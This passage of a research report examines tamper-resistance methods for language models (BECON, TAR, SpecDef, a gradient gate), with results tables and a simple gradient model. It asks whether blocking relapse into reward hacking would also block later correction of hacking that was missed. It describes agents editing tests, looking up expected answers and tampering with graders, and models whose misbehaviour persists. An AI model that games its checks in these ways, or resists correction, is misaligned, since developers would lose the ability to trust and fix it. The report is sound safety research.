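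Nguyen and colleagues tested what each term contributes by fine-tuning versions of Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% from a harmless task and 20% harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of replies to 699 malicious questions that a classifier judged unsafe.

| Harmless task in the mix | Ordinary safety training | With curvature term | With flattening term | With both (BECON) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
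| School maths | 23.94 | 20.13 | 10.40 | 3.72 |
| Film-review sentiment | 36.29 | 12.49 | 13.07 | 11.16 |
| News topics | 34.57 | 13.59 | 15.93 | 13.59 |

The maths results fit the theory well: the curvature term barely helps by itself, the flattening term helps more, and the two together help most. On the other two tasks, the curvature term alone produces nearly all of the benefit, and on news topics adding the flattening term brings no further gain. With a newer model, Qwen3-4B, the curvature term alone beat the full method on maths, with 3.05 against the full method's 4.77.

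The two components are also hard to separate, because L_min is itself a squared gradient, so the "curvature" term also flattens the harmful loss for some examples. The experiment is good evidence that BECON's terms reduce harm in this setting, but weaker evidence about why they do.

### How long the resistance lasts

BECON works fairly well when harmful examples are a minority of the data, as they might be if a customer included some by accident. In the maths experiment, raising the harmful share from 5% to 25% raised the harmful score from 2.00 to 7.06 with BECON, and from 10.68 to 27.85 with ordinary safety training.

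Training on harmful data alone weakens the protection much faster. The table shows how BECON's harmful score changes when the attacker trains for more epochs (complete passes through the data) or uses a higher learning rate.

| Epochs (learning rate 10⁻⁵) | Harmful score | Learning rate (5 epochs) | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.43 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 34.33 |
| 20 | 27.47 | 10⁻⁴ | 47.93 |
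| 50 | 50.21 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 54.79 |
| 100 | 52.50 | 10⁻³ | 54.51 |

An attacker who trains four times as long, or five times as fast, overcomes most of the protection. Rosati and colleagues had already argued that flattening the loss was unlikely to work by itself, because a flat loss tolerates larger learning rates. BECON's curvature term should in principle limit the learning rate, but the attack still succeeded at a learning rate 100 times higher. The term therefore seems much too weak to cause the collapse that SpecDef relies on.

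Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. They did not run these tests on an unprotected model, so the length of the delay is unclear. Most of the figures come from a single run, although three runs at 20 epochs gave a similar average harmful score of 25.55. TAR did worse in the same tests, scoring 42.63 after only five epochs.

The relearning tests that Rosati and colleagues also used for SpecDef give a better measure of how long TAR delays relearning. The table gives the average number of steps to reach 60% accuracy, out of a maximum of 510.

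| Learning rate | Original model | Unlearned with ELM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 93 | 120 | Not reached |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 33 | 126 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 30 | 76 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 23 | 66 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 20 | 66 |

The original model started at 48% accuracy, so ELM, which started at 20%, is a fairer comparison for TAR, which started at 29%. At the lowest learning rate, TAR resisted relearning strongly, and its accuracy was only 31% after 510 steps. At every higher rate, relearning took roughly two and a half to four times as many steps with TAR as with ELM. The simulated attacks may contribute little to this advantage, because GradDiff, a simpler unlearning method that doesn't use them, resisted relearning for about as long at most of the higher rates.

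A delay of this size could be useful if a customer fine-tunes a model briefly and gently. It would matter much less in a capability update, where reinforcement learning may continue for thousands of steps. However, steps of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are not directly comparable, and none of the three methods has results for reinforcement learning.

### What aiming at reward hacking would require

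A developer would first need examples of the hacks to block. Nguyen and colleagues used 4,972 harmful examples in BECON's immunization stage. For reward hacking, the equivalent would be thousands of records of agents editing tests, looking up expected answers or tampering with a scorer. The developer would also need an honest response to each task for BECON, or matched pairs of hacks and honest solutions for TAR's preference loss.

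The examples would have to cover hacks that the developer has not yet seen. There is some evidence that protection can carry over to new data. When the harmful 10% of the maths mix came from a different dataset, BECON's harmful score was 2.48, compared with 11.30 for ordinary safety training. But both datasets contained harmful requests and harmful answers, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that protection may weaken when the new harm is very different from the examples. A model protected against learning to edit tests might still learn to exploit a careless grader.

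How well an obstruction works also depends on the form of training. Reinforcement learning that rewards a hack and supervised training on a record of it both make the hack more likely, so an obstruction built against one might partly work against the other. But the real threat is reinforcement learning, and to simulate it with TAR, the developer would have to run it inside every simulated attack, which would take far more compute than 64 steps on a fixed dataset.

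The developer would also need examples of the training that should remain possible. Of the three methods, only the condition-number method has a term that keeps a harmless task easy to learn. TAR's retain loss preserves the model's existing behavior on harmless text rather than its ability to learn, although TAR models could still be trained to improve at economics. BECON's main objective includes no harmless data, so any selectivity has to come from the choice of harmful examples.

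To add a term for harmless learning, the developer would have to collect samples of future training in advance, including customers' tasks, new coding problems, and corrections for faults it may not yet have found. Those samples would also have to differ from the hacks in a way that the method can use. In the linear case, the method can distinguish them only by their inputs, but an agent that fixes a program and one that rewrites its tests may both start from the same folder and failing test.

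## Why blocking a hack can block its correction

An agent with a failing test can repair the program or rewrite the test, and training that makes one choice more likely makes the other less likely. An obstruction that slows training toward rewriting the test may therefore also slow training away from it. SpecDef clearly has this effect, because it slows training on any data. The effect is less obvious for BECON, which flattens the loss only on examples of harm.

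### One prompt with two responses

The simplest case is an illustration, not a model of a real system. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a hack and an honest solution. A single number z expresses the model's leaning toward the hack, and the probability of the hack is:

p = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At z = 0 the model hacks half the time, and a higher z means more hacking. The gradient of z with respect to the weights is ∇z. If ∇z is large, small changes to the weights can greatly change how often the model hacks.

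Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of whichever response appears in the training example. The gradients for the two responses are:

∇ log p(hack) = (1 − p) · ∇z

∇ log p(honest) = −p · ∇z

The two gradients are multiples of ∇z and point in opposite directions, so anything that shortens ∇z weakens both kinds of training by the same factor. The first gradient would also be small if p were close to 1, but BECON also trains the model to respond safely, so in the two-response case its flattening term can work only by shortening ∇z. The same argument applies to Booster, another defence, which penalizes the progress that one step of harmful fine-tuning would make, according to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing such methods. The argument is weaker for TAR, which trains a safeguard to withstand simulated attacks, because TAR doesn't target ∇z directly.

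Reinforcement learning gives the same result. If the grader pays r_hack for the hack and r_honest for the honest solution, the expected reward V and its gradient are:

V = p · r_hack + (1 − p) · r_honest

∇V = p(1 − p)(r_hack − r_honest) · ∇z

A flawed grader might give the hack a reward of 1 and the honest solution a reward of 0. Once the developer fixes the grader so that it swaps these rewards, the gradient reverses direction but keeps the same magnitude.

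The table compares a ∇z of length 2 with one a hundred times shorter, both at p = 0.4. It also shows how far one step of plain gradient descent, with learning rate η, moves z.

| Training | Gradient length before | Gradient length after | Change in z before | Change in z after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the hack | 1.2 | 0.012 | +2.4η | +0.00024η |
| Supervised, on the honest solution | 0.8 | 0.008 | −1.6η | −0.00016η |
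| Reinforcement, hack pays 1 | 0.48 | 0.0048 | +0.96η | +0.000096η |
| Reinforcement, honest solution pays 1 | 0.48 | 0.0048 | −0.96η | −0.000096η |

The change in z shrinks ten-thousandfold because ∇z affects both the length of the step and how much a step of a given length changes the choice. The obstruction is not selective here, since a supervised example of the hack changes z 1.5 times as much as an honest one both before and after the obstruction is introduced.

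Correction can still take more steps than relapse, because the factor multiplying ∇z is smaller for honest examples when hacking is rare. At p = 0.02, the gradient from a hack is 49 times as large as the gradient from an honest example. If ∇z stays constant and the steps are small, cutting the hacking rate from 2% to 0.2% with honest examples takes about 90 times as many steps as raising it from 2% to 50% with hacks. The obstruction multiplies both step counts by 10,000, so correction remains slower. Preference training, which compares a hack directly with an honest solution, avoids the small factor p, but its gradient is still a multiple of ∇z, so the obstruction weakens it too.

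### How much of this survives in real training

Most fine-tuning of language models uses Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If an obstruction makes every gradient 100 times smaller, Adam largely scales them back up, so the weights move about as far per step as before. But each movement has only a hundredth of its previous effect on z. Adam therefore removes one of the two factors of 100, for both relapse and correction. A trainer could try to compensate for the other factor with a higher learning rate, at the risk of disturbing behaviour that the obstruction didn't protect.

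Nguyen and colleagues ran their attacks with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and BECON resisted them at first. This suggests that rescaling doesn't cancel the effect straight away. The resistance faded as the attacks went on, as one would expect if the weights start in a flat region and eventually leave it. A developer who trained for long enough could presumably move the weights out of that region too, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't try to correct a remaining fault.

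Adam also rescales the combined gradient of a whole batch, not each prompt's gradient separately. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that a prompt with a tiny gradient therefore still contributes almost nothing next to prompts with normal ones. This could help the developer, because an obstruction confined to hackable prompts might slow relapse more than correction. In a capability update, a few hackable tasks might be mixed with thousands of ordinary ones, whose gradients would outweigh the weakened pull toward hacking. In a corrective run made up only of hackable tasks, every gradient would be small and Adam would scale them all up. This advantage is only a prediction, and it would disappear if the developer mixed the corrective examples into a larger training run.

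Real responses are also many tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and there are far more than two of them. Razin and colleagues prove a limit on the reinforcement learning gradient that covers this case:

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · N · γ · SD(r)^(2/3)

V(x) is the expected reward on prompt x, and N is the length of the response in tokens. γ measures how sensitive the model's next-token scores are to its weights at the most sensitive point in any possible response. SD(r) is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses. Swapping the rewards for hacks and honest solutions doesn't change the right-hand side, so a small enough γ limits training in both directions. The limit is less informative about a targeted obstruction, such as making the model less sensitive on the text of known hacks. That may hardly change γ, because the most sensitive point could be in other text.

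For targeted methods, a more useful argument starts from the hack itself. When training moves the weights by a small amount Δθ, the log-probability of a given hack changes by at most about:

‖∇ log p(hack)‖ · ‖Δθ‖

This holds for responses of any length and for any training data. If a defence has made the gradient of a hack's log-probability very small, a small change to the weights can't raise or lower the hack's probability much. Better corrective examples won't solve this problem, at least while the weights stay in the region where the gradient is small.

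The argument applies only to hacks whose gradients the defence shrank. BECON's curvature term makes the gradient larger for some groups of examples, so it could affect some hacks differently from others. A two-response model also leaves out side effects of training. An honest example and a hack may begin with the same steps, such as reading the task and running the tests, and differ only once the agent opens either the program or the test file. The two kinds of training compete at that choice. Training on the rest of the honest example also teaches the agent how to write a good repair, and this extra learning might move the weights far enough to leave the flat region sooner.

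A developer might instead correct the model on prompts that the obstruction never covered. One supervised step on an honest answer to prompt x′ changes the hacking score on prompt x by roughly:

Δz(x) ≈ −η · p(x′) · ∇z(x) · ∇z(x′)

If the obstruction shrank ∇z(x) a hundredfold and left ∇z(x′) unchanged, corrective training on x′ changes the behaviour on x 100 times less than it would have without the obstruction, while training on x itself changes it 10,000 times less. Training on x′ helps only if the two gradients point in similar directions, meaning that what the model learns on one prompt carries over to the other. Similarly, if the defence made the model insensitive to changes in some layers, training the other layers can still change the behaviour.

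These routes weaken the argument that obstruction blocks correction, but they also weaken the protection against relearning hacks. A customer who fine-tunes every layer also trains the unprotected ones, and hacks learned on prompts the protection doesn't cover can spread to prompts it does. A route gives the developer an advantage only if other training is unlikely to use it.

### When the first correction missed something

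The shared gradient does the most damage when a model still hacks in some situations and nobody has noticed. The obstruction then protects both the remaining hacking and the successful correction from later training.

Suppose a corrected agent hacks in 1% of ordinary coding tasks but in 60% of tasks that use an unfamiliar testing framework. If those tasks make up 2% of its work, its overall hacking rate is about 2.2%, which could look like a success. The developer obstructs the weights and later discovers the 60% rate. Before the obstruction, with a ∇z of length 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent on honest examples would have cut that rate to 5% in roughly 50 steps. If the obstruction shrinks ∇z a hundredfold, the same correction takes more than 500,000 steps. Adam would recover part of the lost speed, but correction would still have been much easier before the obstruction.

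Corrections do leave gaps like this. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three ways of preventing or removing broad misbehaviour that a model picks up from narrow training:

- mixing good examples into the training data
- training on good examples afterwards
- inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it unasked

All three interventions left models that misbehaved when a prompt contained cues resembling the original bad examples. With some training setups, models misbehaved on standard evaluations only when those cues were present. The interventions were still useful, since they often removed the misbehaviour in ordinary contexts and made it less frequent in others. The experiments were small and artificial, and they didn't involve obstruction.

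*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) proposes that such behaviour comes back because the situations a model meets during suppression training differ from those that arise when later training reactivates the behaviour. For instance, an agent might learn not to start editing a test file but never learn what to do once the file is open and half changed. If this is right, evaluations that resemble the corrective training will also miss those situations.

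Reinforcement learning may be a poor tool for removing the hacking that remains. If the model hacks almost every time in the missed situation, it rarely produces an honest solution for the grader to reward. The gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of hacking, and at p = 0.99 this factor is only about 0.01. For supervised training on an honest example, the corresponding factor is 0.99.

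Razin and colleagues found this problem in ordinary tasks. They measured the spread of rewards on seven text-generation datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of them, many prompts produced responses with almost identical, poor rewards, and reinforcement learning barely improved those rewards. Raising the learning rate or encouraging more varied responses didn't solve the problem. A short round of supervised training beforehand did help. On some datasets, supervised training on just 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

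A developer facing entrenched hacking would therefore want to start by training the model on supervised examples of honest solutions. But an obstruction that shrinks the gradient ∇z weakens this training.

How much hacking an obstruction preserves depends on how widely it applies. If it covers only the kinds of hack in the defender's examples, it may not affect the unfamiliar framework. The developer could then correct the model there as usual, but the obstruction would give no protection there either. Rosati and colleagues' generalization condition requires the obstruction to cover hacks that nobody has seen, which increases the chance that it will also cover existing hacking that nobody has found. The developer can't check for this directly, because a test would reveal the hacking only if it included the situation the developer missed.

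### Evidence that resistance works in both directions

Studies of models that were not deliberately made to resist training give some idea of whether resistance protects good behaviour more than bad. They are only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because they mostly concern safety training, harmful fine-tuning or writing style.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) report resistance that favours bad behaviour less than the title suggests. They fine-tuned pre-trained models and saved copies at different stages. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although in the closest one the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721.

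In another experiment, researchers trained Llama-2-7B on safe answers and then counted how many unsafe examples it took to bring the model back close to its pre-trained behaviour. It took 961 after training on 1,000 safe examples but only 729 after training on 10,000, so more alignment training made the model return faster.

Ji and colleagues also reversed the order, training models on negative film reviews first and positive ones afterwards. The models rebounded in the same way. On this account, models resist being moved away from their pre-training, whether the move is good or bad. The reversed experiment is also a rough test of later correction, and its result is encouraging because a fault that came from brief fine-tuning proved easy to reverse.

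The implications for reward hacking are unclear. A model usually learns to hack during reinforcement learning, after pre-training, so the same tendency might help a developer remove the hacking. But a relapse into hacking would then need another explanation, because it would not be a return to pre-training. A long reinforcement learning run may also change a model more deeply than a few thousand supervised examples do.

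Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of repeated correction in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They tried to make four safety-trained models harmful, then tried to make two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, safe again. They compared six fine-tuning methods and measured the share of unsafe replies to 1,900 questions. With LoRA, 13 harmful examples were enough to compromise every model except Gemma. Only ORPO, which trains a model to imitate preferred answers and favor them over rejected ones, compromised Gemma.

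When Zhang and colleagues applied safety training to versions of Gemma that had resisted harmful training, three of the six methods made the model less safe. Safety training partly repaired the version that ORPO had made harmful. DPO, which relies on comparisons alone, generally restored Llama's safety best but reduced its general ability.

They also put Llama through five rounds of harmful training, each followed by safety training, using ORPO throughout. Both kinds of training became less effective over the rounds, with harmful training producing fewer unsafe replies and safety training leaving more of them. General ability also declined modestly. This is direct evidence that later correction can become less effective as resistance builds up. However, the resistance came from the repeated training itself and was not designed to protect either behaviour. It is also unclear how general the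 pattern is, because the repeated rounds used only one model and one training method.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026), from OpenAI, reports a more hopeful result. The researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning in which 5% of the data rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned both this model and one that had not been through the reinforcement learning stage to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, with higher scores being better.

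| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall with beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Model Spec compliance | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model with beneficial traits still learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the other model had no reinforcement learning. A large amount of any reinforcement learning might make existing behaviour harder to change. If long training entrenches whatever it rewards, training with a flawed grader could entrench reward hacking just as firmly.

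They didn't try to correct either model afterwards, but they did test whether prompts could still steer the model with beneficial traits, this time comparing it with a model given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. A prompt encouraging careful medical advice raised the average score by about 0.09 in both models, while a harmful prompt lowered it by 0.12 in the model with beneficial traits and by 0.25 in the other. The model with beneficial traits was therefore less affected by the harmful prompt and about as responsive to the helpful one, but prompts, unlike corrective training, leave the weights unchanged.

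In the two-response model, training on beneficial traits might work by pushing z far down without shortening ∇z. z would then have to rise further before the model relapsed, but the developer could still correct any remaining hacking at normal speed. If the training shortened ∇z instead, it would carry the same risk as a deliberate obstruction. The scores after harmful fine-tuning can't distinguish these two cases, but a round of corrective training could.

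Good character may also give limited protection when the reward favours hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that first learned a set of rules or values and then had reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking. There was no clear difference in later hacking between models that had learned only the rules and models that had also learned values to support them. Resistance to bad medical examples may therefore be a poor predictor of resistance to a flawed grader.

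Deliberately training a model to resist change can protect a fault as well. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that tamper-resistance training also made an unwanted behaviour harder to train away.

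## What obstruction costs in customization, updates and general ability

Obstruction can have drawbacks even if the model never needs correcting. Customers and the developer may find the model harder to train, and it may have lost some ability even before further training. The measurements of these drawbacks come from work on unlearning and on defences against harmful fine-tuning, and none involves a model trained out of reward hacking.

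### Three costs that look alike

Papers on immunization usually report one score per harmless task, after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. A low score can have several causes. Suppose an ordinary model scores 60% on a coding task at release and 75% after 1,000 training steps, while three obstructed models all score 65% after the same training:

- Model A scored only 50% at release, then gained the usual 15 points. It lost ability but still learns normally.
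- Model B scored 60% at release but learns a third as fast. It will reach 75% after 3,000 steps.
- Model C scored 60% at release and will stay at 65% however long anyone trains it.

Let S(k) be the obstructed model's score after k steps, and let k(s) be the number of steps it needs to reach a score of s. S₀ and k₀ are the same quantities for the ordinary model. The three costs are then:

lost ability at release = S₀(0) − S(0)

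slowdown = k(s) / k₀(s)

lost final score = max S₀ − max S

More training can make up for a slowdown, but it doesn't fix a lower final score, at least while the obstruction is in place. To separate the three costs, a tester needs both models' scores at release and at several points during training.

### Short runs on harmless data

Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether models protected with TAR, which rehearses attacks during training, could still learn economics. They fine-tuned two models on economics texts for two passes through the data, one protected against relearning dangerous biology and the other against relearning dangerous chemistry. The table gives each model's accuracy on school-level economics questions and on questions about its blocked subject.

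| Protected subject | Economics before | Economics after | Blocked subject before | Blocked subject after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 59.7% | 64.7% | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| Chemistry | 58.6% | 62.8% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

Both models gained four or five points, and neither recovered much of the blocked knowledge. But no unprotected model went through the same training, so that gain could be all of the improvement they would have made without protection, or only half of it. Some of the gain may also be recovery from TAR, which had already lowered the models' general knowledge scores. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lowest rate in the simulated biology attacks, so the result applies to fine-tuning at low learning rates.

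Nguyen and colleagues included an unprotected model in their tests of BECON, which flattens the loss on harmful examples and makes its curvature uneven. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on three harmless tasks.

| Task | Not immunized | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST2) | 93.90% | 93.50% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 84.10% | 88.47% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 18.17% | 15.97% |

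The gain on news topics is twice as large as the loss on maths, so these results don't show a consistent harm. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the maths result means BECON does not fully preserve trainability.

BECON combines ordinary safety training with obstruction terms, and a separate comparison suggests that the safety training caused the loss in maths. A model with ordinary safety training alone reached 12.23% after the same maths fine-tuning, almost four points below BECON. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, BECON also beat ordinary safety training on all three harmless tasks with each of three models, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B. On maths, Qwen2-7B reached 67.93% with BECON and 64.66% without it. In these short runs, the obstruction terms seem to have helped the models learn harmless tasks, if they had any effect.

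For SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues measured harmless learning only in the small two-spirals network, not in a language model.

### A gate that blocks some examples completely

Another method controls, for each training example, whether the model can learn from it. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed gate after the model's last main layer. The gate leaves the model's answers unchanged but can stop the gradient from reaching earlier layers.

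To build the gate, the developer runs about 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs through the model and records its internal state h for each. The developer then constructs a matrix W for which hW is close to zero on all of them. If the harmful states all lay on a flat sheet, W would measure how far a new state is from the sheet. For each training example, the gate computes:

r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

If r(h) is at or below a threshold τ, the gate sets the gradient to zero, so the earlier layers learn nothing from that example. Otherwise, the gradient passes through normally. The method assumes that users can train most of the weights but cannot remove the gate.

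The threshold determines how much harmless training is also blocked. Huang and colleagues first set it high enough to block every harmful example in the developer's collection. For two of their three sources of harmful examples, all harmless examples still passed. For the third, BeaverTails, only 79% of harmless examples passed in Qwen3-14B and 69% in Llama-3.1-8B.

How much a 69% pass rate hinders training depends on which examples the gate blocks. If it blocked them at random, the trainer would need about 45% more data to get the same number through. But the gate blocks the harmless examples that produce internal states most like those produced by harmful ones, so the losses will probably be concentrated in particular topics. If it blocked every example of some skill, the model could learn that skill only indirectly, from other examples, however long the training lasted. Such a gate could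 lower the model's final score as well as slow its learning.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether harmless training would disrupt the gate. They trained the last five layers of each model on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, for four passes. Every 20 steps, they measured what share of harmless examples would pass if the gate blocked 95% of the harmful ones. That share stayed at 100% in three of the six combinations of model and harmful data, at 95% or higher in two more, and above 75% in the hardest case.

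The researchers re-tuned the threshold at each check to get these pass rates. A released model would have a fixed threshold, and the threshold needed to block 95% shifted noticeably early in training. The test shows only that the gate can still separate harmless examples from harmful ones. It does not measure how much the models learned from Alpaca, or whether they learned more slowly than models without a gate.

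### Why a capability update is a harder test

The harmless fine-tuning tests resemble small customization jobs. BECON's maths test used 1,000 examples, and TAR's economics test made two passes through its data. Two of BECON's three tasks only require the model to sort short texts into categories, and scores on film reviews were already so high that a moderate slowdown might not show. Maths left the most room for improvement, and BECON fell furthest behind the unprotected model on that task.

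The harmless data in these tests also had little in common with the behaviour that the defence blocked. Economics texts don't resemble instructions for making pathogens, and film reviews don't resemble harmful requests. A capability update for a coding agent would run for much longer and might use the same kind of tasks on which the agent first learned to edit its tests.

TAR could do badly in that situation. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR resists an attack, the attacked model also scores poorly on harmless questions. They accept this in an attacker's model, but they warn that an ordinary user whose data contain some of the blocked material could end up with a poor model too. Keeping such material out is difficult. Their own harmless instruction data turned out to contain a significant amount of it, so they had to clean the data and retrain their models.

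In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data, so the developer can't clean it in advance. If some attempts at a coding task are hacks and the grader rewards them, the update trains the behaviour that the defence blocks. A TAR-protected model might then lose coding ability rather than just fail to learn the hack. This prediction is based on supervised training on dangerous knowledge, and the version of TAR that protects refusals may behave differently.

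BECON worked much better with mixed data. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the harmful share of the maths training set from zero to 25%, accuracy on maths fell only from 15.97% to 15.57%. But the maths problems were easy to tell apart from the harmful requests, and the run was short. Since BECON's protection fades in longer training on harmful data, a long update might eventually overcome any slowdown and remove the protection against relapse at the same time.

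The main difficulty with the gate would be covering enough kinds of hack. Huang and colleagues found that an exact W exists only for tens of harmful examples. An approximate W can handle more, but with enough examples the harmful and harmless states overlap and no fixed threshold separates them well. A developer who wanted to cover many kinds of hack would need a large, varied set of examples, which would make the gate more likely to also block honest work on failing tests. The gate's input includes the answer as well as the question, so it might still distinguish a repair from a hack that begins in the same folder.

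### Ability lost before any further training

TAR has the largest measured loss of general ability at release. Tamirisa and colleagues measured this with MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, leaving out subjects close to the blocked one. Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7% with the biology safeguard, from 68.2% to 56.5% with the chemistry safeguard, and from 68.2% to 60.7% with the cybersecurity safeguard.

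Some of this loss comes from the initial safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal states on dangerous text, rather than from making the model hard to retrain. The biology experiments show what the safeguard and the rehearsed attacks each contribute. Guessing would score 25%.

| Version | MMLU | Biology before attacks | Biology after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
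| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Rehearsed attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both, low weight on resistance | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| Both, high weight on resistance | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The initial safeguard alone lowers the MMLU score by 7.6 points. Adding rehearsed attacks at the low weight greatly improves resistance and even recovers some of the lost ability, perhaps because this stage also trains on harmless text. Raising the weight fourfold lowers the MMLU score by another 7.8 points but reduces accuracy after attacks by only 4.7 points. Most of the resistance is therefore already present at the low weight, with a fairly small loss of general ability.

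For a corrected reward hacker, the correction would serve as the initial safeguard. It might damage general ability less than removing a field of knowledge would, because it changes a habit. The refusal version of TAR is a closer comparison. Its model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, still fell from 8.1 to 6.3, even after 100 extra training steps intended to restore general ability.

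That model was also less safe at release. Before any fine-tuning attack, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded 31.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the original model. Tamirisa and colleagues did not prioritize preventing this, and they suggest starting from a stronger safeguard. The equivalent for reward hacking would be a model that relapses more slowly but hacks more often from the start, and its remaining hacking may be harder to remove.

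BECON's losses were smaller and less consistent. The table compares it with the model that had not been immunized.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Not immunized | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 45.66% | 45.14% |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 76.30% | 71.74% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 58.96% | 55.26% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 38.94% | 42.54% |

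Scores fell by four to five points on ARC and nearly four on HellaSwag, which a developer who looked only at MMLU would miss. The comparison doesn't include a model with ordinary safety training alone, so it can't show how much of the damage comes from the obstruction terms. In the maths fine-tuning, ordinary safety training alone did worse than BECON, and the same could be true here.

At release, the gate did not measurably change accuracy on Alpaca questions, which stayed at 66% for Qwen3-14B and 60% for Llama-3.1-8B. This is expected, because a second fixed layer reverses the gate's changes to the model's internal states, and the gate has its intended effect only during training.

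### SpecDef's costs outside the benchmarks

SpecDef also leaves benchmark scores almost unchanged. Rosati and colleagues tried multipliers of 1,000, 100,000 and one billion, and no score on MMLU or three tests of reasoning and common sense changed by more than one point.

The compensating layers that SpecDef inserts make the model bigger. Each is a square matrix with as many rows as the original matrix has outputs. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that adds about 17 million parameters, or 0.2% of an 8-billion-parameter model, so treating five such matrices adds only about 1%. A matrix with 14,336 outputs needs a compensating layer of about 206 million parameters. When Rosati and colleagues treated every layer of a 360-million-parameter model, it grew to 876 million. Multiplying each compensating layer back into its matrix would reverse this growth but also remove the obstruction.

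SpecDef also makes the model numerically fragile. Many people quantize language models, rounding each weight to one of a small number of values to save memory. Rosati and colleagues tried quantization as a possible attack and found that it immediately destroyed the model's numerical stability. If a simple 8-bit scheme covers values from −20,000 to 20,000 with 256 evenly spaced values, the gap between neighbours is about 157, so an ordinary weight of 2 in the same matrix becomes zero. More careful schemes may do better, but a customer who quantizes a SpecDef model in the usual way could break it without doing any training.

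### An outside comparison

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the benchmarks and settings used to test it. *TamperBench* is a more independent check because it puts many defences through the same tests. It measures general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It does not cover BECON, SpecDef or the gate, and it does not measure how well defended models learn new tasks.

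On this test, the TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released scored about 18%, compared with about 45% for the unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Part of the gap was due to formatting, because the TAR model failed to give the letter of its chosen answer in 22% of its responses. When another language model graded the answers by their content, the score rose to 24%. Even then, the loss was much larger than the 12.6 points that Tamirisa and colleagues measured on ordinary MMLU. A different defence, CRL, kept the score at about 45% but gave little protection against deliberate attacks.

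*TamperBench* also includes models to which its researchers applied the defences themselves, using each method's published settings. Two of the methods, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the scores of Llama-3-8B models from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%, and attackers could still make the models harmful. But obstruction may not explain the whole drop. Plain fine-tuning on CTRL's data mix, without its curation method, produced an even lower score of 3%, so the choice of data and training settings can evidently lower scores as much as the defence itself.

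The researchers tuned Booster and a version of TAR on three models, choosing the settings that best resisted a weak attack of at most 64 steps. In five of the six cases, the model lost less general ability with the tuned settings than with the defaults. With Booster, for example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's loss fell from 14 points to 8. Neither method withstood the full-strength attack, even after tuning.

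Developers weighing these losses against the protection gained should give that protection less weight. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods overfit to the attack settings used to build them.

### Which costs researchers have measured

The table sorts the evidence on the four methods by type of cost. "Points" are percentage points of accuracy.

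| Method | Ability lost at release | Slower learning of harmless tasks | Lower final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 7.5 to 12.6 points on MMLU; MT-Bench down from 8.1 to 6.3 | Not measured; economics scores rose 4 to 5 points, with no unprotected model for comparison | Not measured |
| BECON | 0.5 points on MMLU, 4.6 on ARC, 3.7 on HellaSwag; a gain of 3.6 on TruthfulQA | Not measured in steps; scores after short runs were 0.4 points lower, 4.4 higher and 2.2 lower | Not measured |
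| SpecDef | At most 1 point on any benchmark; more parameters; breaks when quantized | Not measured in language models; lower accuracy in a tiny network | Not measured |
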